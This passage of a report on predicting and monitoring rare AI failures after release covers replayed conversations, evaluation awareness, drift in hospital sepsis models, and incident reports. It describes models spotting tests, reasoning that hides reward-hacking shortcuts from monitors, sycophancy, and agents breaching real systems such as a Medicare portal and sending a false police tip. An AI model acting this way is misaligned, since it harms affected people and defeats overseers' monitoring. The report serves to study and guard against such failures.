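Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was generating replies with different software from the live service's, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search may return different pages a month later, and a file may have changed or disappeared.

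Most of the largest errors came from the setting, which is encouraging because engineers can improve it. But the four models were closely related, and the conversations spanned less than eight months. The change in conversations could matter much more if a new model led people to use ChatGPT differently.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make the model look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 real conversations, but never when it recognises a test. Tests will show a rate of 1 per 100,000 if it recognises 99% of them, and 95 per 100,000 if it recognises 5%.

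Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to tell tests from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of ordinary tests as tests, but 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It could recognise the ordinary tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In some of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

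The team also looked for signs in the model's reasoning, written before it answers, that it knew it was being tested. In misalignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations, and the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that.

Replay has worked less well with a newer model doing longer tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety testing, says that Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original records, which came from several models, was 0.76%. Astra's true rate could be higher, because this measure counts only what a model writes in its reasoning, and the report says that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than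 earlier models.

### Replaying the work of agents

An agent can do real damage during a simulation. If a developer replays a task in which the agent deletes files, the agent might delete them again. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

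Simulated tool responses were easy to spot at first. A judge model shown a real and a simulated version of the same task mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the model simulating the tools the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some online services. With these additions, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

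OpenAI has since used this method for two more models. Its graders also rated severity from 0 to 4, which they did not do for the ChatGPT forecasts. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of internal use showed an increase similar to the predicted one. This is the successful forecast most relevant to severe failures so far, but OpenAI published the forecast and the outcome together, so outsiders could not see the forecast before the outcome.

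OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with both its new model, Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. This difference is too large to be chance, but both counts come from simulations, so it doesn't show whether a forecast matched the outcome. Evaluation awareness doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the gap was slightly larger in tasks where neither model showed any. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which by the rule of three is consistent with a rate of up to about one in 18,000 tasks.

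### Other published forecasts

When it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would not break its harassment policy, which amounts to 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The study later found 63.4, so the published forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.4. The revised forecast of 36.5 was further off, even though it came from the more realistic simulation. A more realistic simulation therefore doesn't improve every forecast, though one category isn't enough to show that the changes made the method worse.

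OpenAI published similar estimates for GPT-5.5 in April but never properly checked them. By July, it had changed the simulation so much that it thought the estimates could no longer be compared fairly with the real rates. A developer could avoid this by keeping a copy of the old graders and running them again after release. OpenAI says it will make such checks a priority.

The July report also contains forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol's use in ChatGPT, including a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content and a fall of about 30% in false claims of finished work. Some of the predicted changes may be noise, because OpenAI used a test that would flag about one in ten unchanged categories by chance and did not correct for the number of categories. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking, which is encouraging, but the earlier simulation had underestimated calculator hacking more than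 any other behaviour.

### Using public conversations

Outside auditors can't normally replay ChatGPT's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to let their conversations be published.

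The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these WildChat conversations with several newer models. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the replays at about the real rate. These results are better than one might expect, since the conversations were two or three years old and about 3% of them contained only a greeting.

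Sheahan and Carroll report that the method's errors were about 37 times larger in six categories of behaviour that depend on tools or long tasks than in the other categories. A few extreme cases probably inflate that figure, since 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of 11. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When the graders couldn't see it either, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts of how often models hide uncertainty became about three times worse.

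Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The two rankings of these eleven models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

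This agreement might mean that a model's behavior in everyday conversations predicts its behavior when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as made-up facts, may largely determine Petri's overall scores too. In that case, the agreement is weak evidence about rare, severe failures.

### How rare is too rare

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. This limit matches its sample size of about 200,000 conversations from each of the three older models. A behaviour at exactly that rate would appear only once in each sample on average. If no cases appear in 200,000 replies, the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below one in 67,000.

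The lowest detectable rate is higher for new kinds of misbehaviour, because someone has to notice them. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They found no new kinds in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and concluded, allowing for up to ten possible new kinds, that no new kind occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. The same calculation for 200,000 replayed conversations gives a limit of about one in 10,000. That limit holds only if the search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times, and one success with calculator hacking isn't enough to establish that.

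These rates are far too high for catastrophic failures. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would happen 12,500 times a day. One that occurs once in ten million would still happen 250 times a day, but a simulation of a million replies would have only about a 10% chance of including an example.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. A developer could also apply extreme value forecasts to the replayed conversations. Neither approach would reveal a failure that depends on something missing from the old conversations, such as a backdoor's trigger or a tool that only the new model has. OpenAI therefore still uses red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make a model fail.

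## How inputs, users and updates change a deployed system

A forecast made before release describes one model, one set of users and one version of the surrounding software, all of which later change. Hospitals have some of the best evidence on what happens after release, because they have used prediction models on patients for years and usually find out who fell ill. Chatbot companies have far more users but seldom learn what happened to them.

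### Three kinds of drift

Let x be an input, such as a patient's temperature and blood results, and y the right output, such as whether the patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Drift can change three things:

- p(x), how common each input is. A city hospital that takes over rural clinics will see different patients.
- p(y), how common each outcome is. Sepsis might become rarer.
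- p(y|x), how likely an outcome is for a given input. The same fever might become a weaker sign of sepsis.

p(x), p(y) and p(y|x) often change together, since p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over the inputs. A model that has learned the relation between x and y well can stay accurate through some changes in p(x), but a change in p(y|x) makes its old answers wrong even for familiar inputs. Developers can see a change in p(x) immediately by looking at the inputs. To see a change in p(y) or p(y|x), they need the right answers, which may take weeks to arrive.

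### Sepsis alerts before and during the pandemic

Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.63, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

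Drift over time probably wasn't the main reason for this gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. The two groups therefore defined y differently. Measuring drift requires a fixed definition of y, because otherwise a change of definition will look like a change in the patients.

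In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report that the Michigan hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. The COVID-19 pandemic had caused drift by changing both the mix of patients, p(x), and the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, p(y|x).

Other hospitals saw a similar surge. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. These counts don't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong, since the patients still in hospital may have been sicker on average.

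### How medical AI has performed since

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

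The new version still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from a score of 14 out of 100 in one health system to 37 in another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or receive far more alerts than it expected.

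The Michigan results also show that a change in p(y) alone could make a model's flags less reliable. About 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. The model flagged 60% of them and 17% of the other patients, so about 13% of flagged patients had sepsis. If sepsis became half as common and those two rates stayed the same, only about 7% of flagged patients would have it.

Wong and colleagues collected their data immediately after each hospital installed the new version, so they couldn't see a slow decline. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during that time. Even so, all four got worse:

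| System's task | AUC before release | First six months | Later | Calibration slope before release | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Predicting sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Supporting diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Predicting risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

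A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should have the outcome. The ideal calibration slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so high risks tend to be too high and low risks too low. In the first two systems, the AUC hardly changed during the first six months, so the models still ranked patients almost as well as before. But their risk estimates were already less reliable, which matters because hospitals often act when an estimate passes a fixed threshold.

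The fall in calibration was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in patient demographics. Data from four systems in one organisation can't establish a cause, but input problems are easier to monitor because staff can see a missing blood result immediately, while they had to wait between a day and eight weeks to learn the outcomes.

A model's measured performance can decline partly because the model works. If it warns that a patient will deteriorate and staff prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) points out that treatment can distort the outcomes hospitals use to evaluate a model.

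Some models may keep performing well over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes decline as a potential risk, not a certainty. It cites a study that found a decline in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, but warns that this doesn't mean 91% of pathology tools will get worse.

Recalls give a broader but less detailed picture. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, which suggests many of the faults were present from the start. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, with a median of 458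 days between approval and recall. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% of those without one, though the evidence for a link weakened once the researchers adjusted for other differences between the devices.

A device is recalled only if somebody notices a problem. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a lower recall rate for AI devices than for other devices cleared in the same way. AI devices might be safer, or their failures might be harder to see. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI came with a plan for monitoring after release.

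### How a drift alarm can miss a tenfold rise in failures

Many organisations look for drift by comparing current inputs with older ones. A common measure, especially in credit scoring, is the population stability index. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the formula:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ/qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of inputs that fell into category j in the reference period, and Pⱼ is the share now. The index is zero if nothing has changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring data quality in medical AI, also uses 0.1 as the lower threshold but sets the upper one at 0.2.

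Suppose an AI system handles ten million uses a day and fails 1% of the time for one small group of users. The group grows from 0.01% of traffic to 0.1%, so failures in it rise from 10 a day to 100. The group's own term in the index is

(0.001 − 0.0001) × ln(0.001/0.0001) ≈ 0.002.

Everyone else adds less than 0.000001. The index is therefore about a fiftieth of the level that would normally raise an alarm, although failures have risen tenfold. If the group keeps growing, the figures are:

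| Group's share of traffic | Failures a day | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (reference) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.046 |
| 1.9% | 1,900 | 0.1 |

By the time the alarm sounds, the system is failing 1,900 people a day. A harmless change can trigger the alarm much sooner. For example, if programming questions rose from 30% to 50% of traffic, the index would be 0.17, even if the system answered all of them well.

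The example also assumes that the group has its own category. If the developer sorts inputs into ten broad topics of equal size and the group falls inside one of them, its growth adds less than 0.00001 to the index. If the categories are very fine, some may be empty in the reference period, in which case the formula divides by zero and the index becomes infinite. A developer can avoid this by merging rare categories, but that hides the new inputs.

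The usual alarm levels come from experience, not statistical theory. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a standard error for the index, so that people can test whether a change is larger than chance would produce. With ten million uses a day, a test could easily detect the group's growth from a daily count of 1,000 to 10,000, because chance would normally move a count of 1,000 by only about 30. But with so much traffic, the test would also flag almost every harmless change.

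The index mostly reflects common inputs, but the danger may lie in rare ones. A developer who knows that a group is at risk can count its uses separately and set an alarm for when they double. This doesn't help with a dangerous group that nobody has identified. Comparing inputs alone also can't detect a change in p(y|x), where people ask the same questions but the right answers have changed.

### Rare situations among chatbot users

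In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how often ChatGPT's users showed signs of serious distress:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

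In the first row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them is about 1.2 million people (Australian Psychological Society, *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*).

These rates measure how often dangerous situations arise, not how often the system fails in them. A developer can use them to calculate the exposure, N, for one kind of rare, severe failure. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.05% is 1.25 million messages. If ChatGPT answered one in 1,000 of those badly, it would give 1,250 bad answers a day to people who might be suicidal.

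OpenAI estimated that a recent update had cut unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it didn't give the actual failure rate in ordinary use. On a test of more than 1,000 conversations about these subjects, its automated grader rated 91% of the new model's answers acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous model. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause bad answers, so the remaining 9% isn't an estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

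The prevalence figures are also uncertain because the signs are so rare. Suppose 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, and a grader finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Two-thirds of the flagged messages would be false alarms, and the estimated rate would be three times too high. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. Clinicians who rated the same answers as desirable or undesirable agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

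*Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), covers a wider and less familiar kind of harm. It looked for conversations that could disempower users, meaning that they end up with false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is following them, or write all of a user's romantic messages, which the user then sends unchanged.

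The researchers took 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe ratings were most common for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

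They also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since many people never return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

With 1.5 million conversations, the grader's errors affect the results more than sampling error does. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on the four-level scale, a moderate case rated as severe is still within one level. If 1% of conversations were moderate and the grader rated one in 20 of them severe, those mistakes alone would make 0.05% of all conversations appear severe. The first filter also missed about one in ten relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues say their figures give a broad picture rather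 than precise rates.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. If a tenth of all conversations moved from software to relationships and the rate for each topic stayed the same, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points without any change to the model.

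Something like this may have happened during 2025. The team also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025. Risky topics also became more common, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the rates within those topics rose too. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the rise took several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or, as the models made fewer ordinary mistakes, users may have left fewer ratings about them, so personal conversations made up more of the sample. The data can't separate these explanations.

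Both companies' estimates of current rates date from late 2025, and newer models may give different results. OpenAI also warns that its later measurements may not be directly comparable, because its methods and definitions keep changing.

### When the risk changes but the model doesn't

Someone can change the software around a model without changing the model's parameters. Finlayson and colleagues note that a routine update to a hospital's record system can change the definition of a variable, so that a model receives a different quantity under the old name. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms. Two of them silently stopped running. In one case, somebody had changed the text description attached to a type of scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. The team noticed because a weekly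 count of runs, a much simpler check than any drift index, had dropped to zero.

Changes to the software around a model can also make a system safer. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). After such a change, testing only the default model no longer shows what a person in crisis will experience, which also depends on whether the software recognises the distress.

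Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail. If each reply has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of going badly wrong, a conversation with five replies has a 0.5% chance of at least one failure, and one with 200 replies has an 18% chance. The chance per reply may also rise as the conversation goes on. Sharma and colleagues found that most patterns involving distorted beliefs escalated, with the user building on each confirmation from Claude. OpenAI estimates that its models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

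Memory can extend the same process over months. When a developer lets a chatbot remember earlier conversations, notes from them become part of the input, so two people who type the same question give the model different inputs. If a model confirms a false belief in March and stores it as a fact about the user, the note can affect its answers in April. A test that starts every conversation without stored notes would miss this. Some users in Anthropic's study made their own form of memory by keeping files that preserved a romantic partner's identity from one conversation to the next.

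The same mistake can become more severe when a model gets new tools, such as the ability to run its own commands. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users sent messages that Claude had written or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately. If a tool had sent the messages automatically, the users could not have read them first.

Newly discovered misuse changes p(x), the probability that people use a given prompt. Suppose a certain prompt elicits dangerous instructions from a model half the time, but only one person knows it and tries it once a month. If that person posts it online and 10,000 people each try it once the next day, we would expect 5,000 failures. The prompt's elicitation probability is still 50%, so an accurate old estimate of it would still be correct, but the old estimate of how often people use the prompt would be outdated.

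The right answer to a question can also change. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. Once many patients take them, a model trained on earlier patients gives wrong risk estimates. Similarly, a chatbot that relies on what it learned in training may keep recommending a dose after doctors have lowered it.

### What monitoring can't see

Privacy rules limit what developers can learn from real use, often for good reasons. Anthropic's researchers mostly read model-written summaries of groups of similar conversations, with no exact quotations. They noticed that the summaries weren't always accurate. Each summary also describes what many conversations have in common, so it would probably omit a new kind of failure that occurred in three of 1.5 million conversations.

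The study also treated each conversation separately, so it could miss someone who asks a chatbot for advice on decisions fifty times a week and may be unable to decide anything alone. Each of those conversations could look the same as one from a person who asks about a single decision, which may be sensible use. The team had to use rated conversations to study the trend because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. The study left out users with clearly malicious aims, so its rates don't apply to them.

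User ratings are a poor substitute for this missing information. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because the user didn't know it was false. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A developer who watched only for unhappy users would therefore miss some of these harms.

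Hospitals may also stop having people check an AI system's results. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses systems that would report X-rays as normal without a radiologist. Hospitals could no longer find errors by comparing radiologists' reports, so the paper suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection. This would reveal common mistakes, but if only one in 10,000 cleared X-rays had been dangerously misread, radiologists would need to re-read about 30,000 to be fairly sure of finding one, by the rule of three.

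## What incident reports show

When testing and monitoring both miss a failure, the developer may discover it only through a complaint or a search of old records. If the developer publishes what happened, other people can learn that this kind of failure is possible and often how it happened, but usually not how common it is.

### What one failure proves

One confirmed failure rules out a probability of zero, at least for that version of the system in those conditions. It can also show that an estimate is probably wrong. Suppose a developer has calculated that a failure happens once in a billion uses, and it happens within the first million. If the estimate were right, the chance of this would be only about 0.1%. This evidence is much weaker if somebody picked the failure from a list of a thousand with similar estimates, since about one of them should happen that early even if all the estimates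 are right.

A single failure gives only a rough estimate of how often a system fails. If a system fails once in n uses, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.025/n to 5.6/n, a more than 200-fold range. This interval assumes that n is known and that someone noticed every failure, but neither is true for most published incidents.

Researchers can estimate how often a model misbehaves in a given scenario by turning an incident into a test. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute later replayed the scenario to measure how often the model attacked, as it reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). That frequency is an elicitation probability for one scenario. Estimating the rate in real use would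 also require knowing how often similar scenarios arise.

### Two training signals with unintended effects

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Most users probably found this annoying at worst, but the same behaviour could be dangerous for the much smaller number of users in a crisis.

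In post-training, GPT-4o learned from several reward signals that scored its answers in different ways. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. People tend to rate agreement highly, and Sharma and colleagues later found a similar bias in users' ratings of Claude.

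The update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. But their approval was weak evidence of safety, because the model had been rewarded for answers that users approved of. Although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, OpenAI released it because the other results were good. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release checks didn't include a test for flattery, which could probably have caught the problem.

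By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. Even a fault this short can reach many vulnerable people. At the rates reported for later in 2025, ChatGPT would receive about five million messages with signs of suicidal thoughts in four days, though the number may have been lower in April.

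Google found that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning in one of its own training runs (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Developers read this reasoning to look for misbehaviour such as reward hacking. The model could reduce the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts there.

According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

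A grader that relied only on the reasoning could have caught at most 88.8% of shortcuts at the start of training and 63.6% at the end. A developer using it might have concluded that the model was improving, but checking the solutions as well would have revealed the problem.

Google has fairly good evidence for the cause, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the visible reasoning. OpenAI described its explanation for GPT-4o's flattery as an early assessment, and retraining the model without the new signal would be a stronger test. The Google run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so it put no users at risk.

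### Agents that reached real systems

In four cybersecurity tests built by one outside company, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in tests of this kind.

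Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the four incidents to poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier testing had found both problems, and Anthropic had described them in previous reports on its models. Checking the internet connection before each test would probably have prevented all four incidents.

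Anthropic found three of the incidents in a search of 141,006 test runs. The three incidents involved six runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the records so that it could disclose the incidents quickly, but the agents missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed this group in August while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The group contained a fourth incident, from January.

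Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, so the search may be worse at finding unfamiliar incidents.

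OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got out of an isolated cybersecurity test in July 2026 and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. While investigating that incident, OpenAI reviewed older runs and learned that an agent had breached an Australian government website in June.

That agent was working on a question about medical spending, without the safeguards typical of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the breach and its handling of it.

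Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline of the breach from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The breach happened on June 18, US time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, 55 days later, and the company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on September 10, after another 29 days. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The government told the public on September 24 (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

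According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before sending a detailed account, but it accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had published quickly and corrected its count later. An early notice can be incomplete, but it lets the owner of a vulnerable website start fixing the problem immediately.

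Also in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to find and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other unintended actions on real websites and calls their impact minimal. The company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Testing the model on a copy of the police site could have revealed the same behaviour without sending the police anything.

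| Case | Happened | Found | Disclosed | Main cause | Could earlier testing have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | April 24–25, 2025 | By April 27 | The following week, with a full account on May 2 | New reward signal, combined with other changes | Probably, with a test for flattery |
| Google's training penalty | Before October 2026 | In a later analysis of the run | October 13, 2026 | Penalty applied to written reasoning | Yes, by checking the solutions too |
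| Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | By August 12 | To the agency on September 10, to the public on September 24 | Agent with fewer safeguards could reach live websites | Perhaps, in an isolated copy of the web |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | One in January 2026, three by July | Three by July 30, the fourth after a further search | July 30 and September 9 | Misconfigured internet access and reckless models | Yes, by checking the connection |
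| False police tip | July 2026 | About two months later | October 2026 | Model could submit forms on live websites | Perhaps, on a copy of the site |

### Do the cases share a cause?

The cases only partly support the idea that severe failures come from a changed setting, a wrong assumption about the environment and slow detection. GPT-4o's new reward signal was clearly a changed setting. But "changed setting" covers all five cases only if it also includes a network mistake and safeguards that someone switched off on purpose, and almost any failure would fit a definition that broad.

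The clearest example of models wrongly assuming something about their environment came from Anthropic's tests, where their instructions said they were offline. But correcting such an assumption may not be enough. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed the incident in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the attack rate.

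Detection was slow in the three cases with agents on the internet and fast for GPT-4o, perhaps partly because ordinary users could see GPT-4o's flattery themselves. The people who received the false police tip had no particular reason to suspect an AI model, and the Medicare agency learned of its breach from OpenAI.

Even a feature that all five cases shared might not predict failures. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If developers make changes before 90% of failures and before 90% of uneventful weeks, knowing about a change doesn't help forecast a failure. To test the pattern, someone would have to compare these incidents with similar releases and test runs in which nothing went wrong.

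Patterns in incident reports are harder to trust because outsiders can study only the failures that someone noticed and disclosed. Suppose obvious and subtle failures are equally common, but the public learns of 80% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones. About 94% of the published cases would then be obvious failures.

Selection can also distort the delays. A company may quietly fix a fault that it finds within an hour, which would make published cases look slower than average. But any recent list also omits the faults that take longest to find and those that nobody will ever find. For example, a fault from July 2026 that takes a year to find could not have been published by December 2026.

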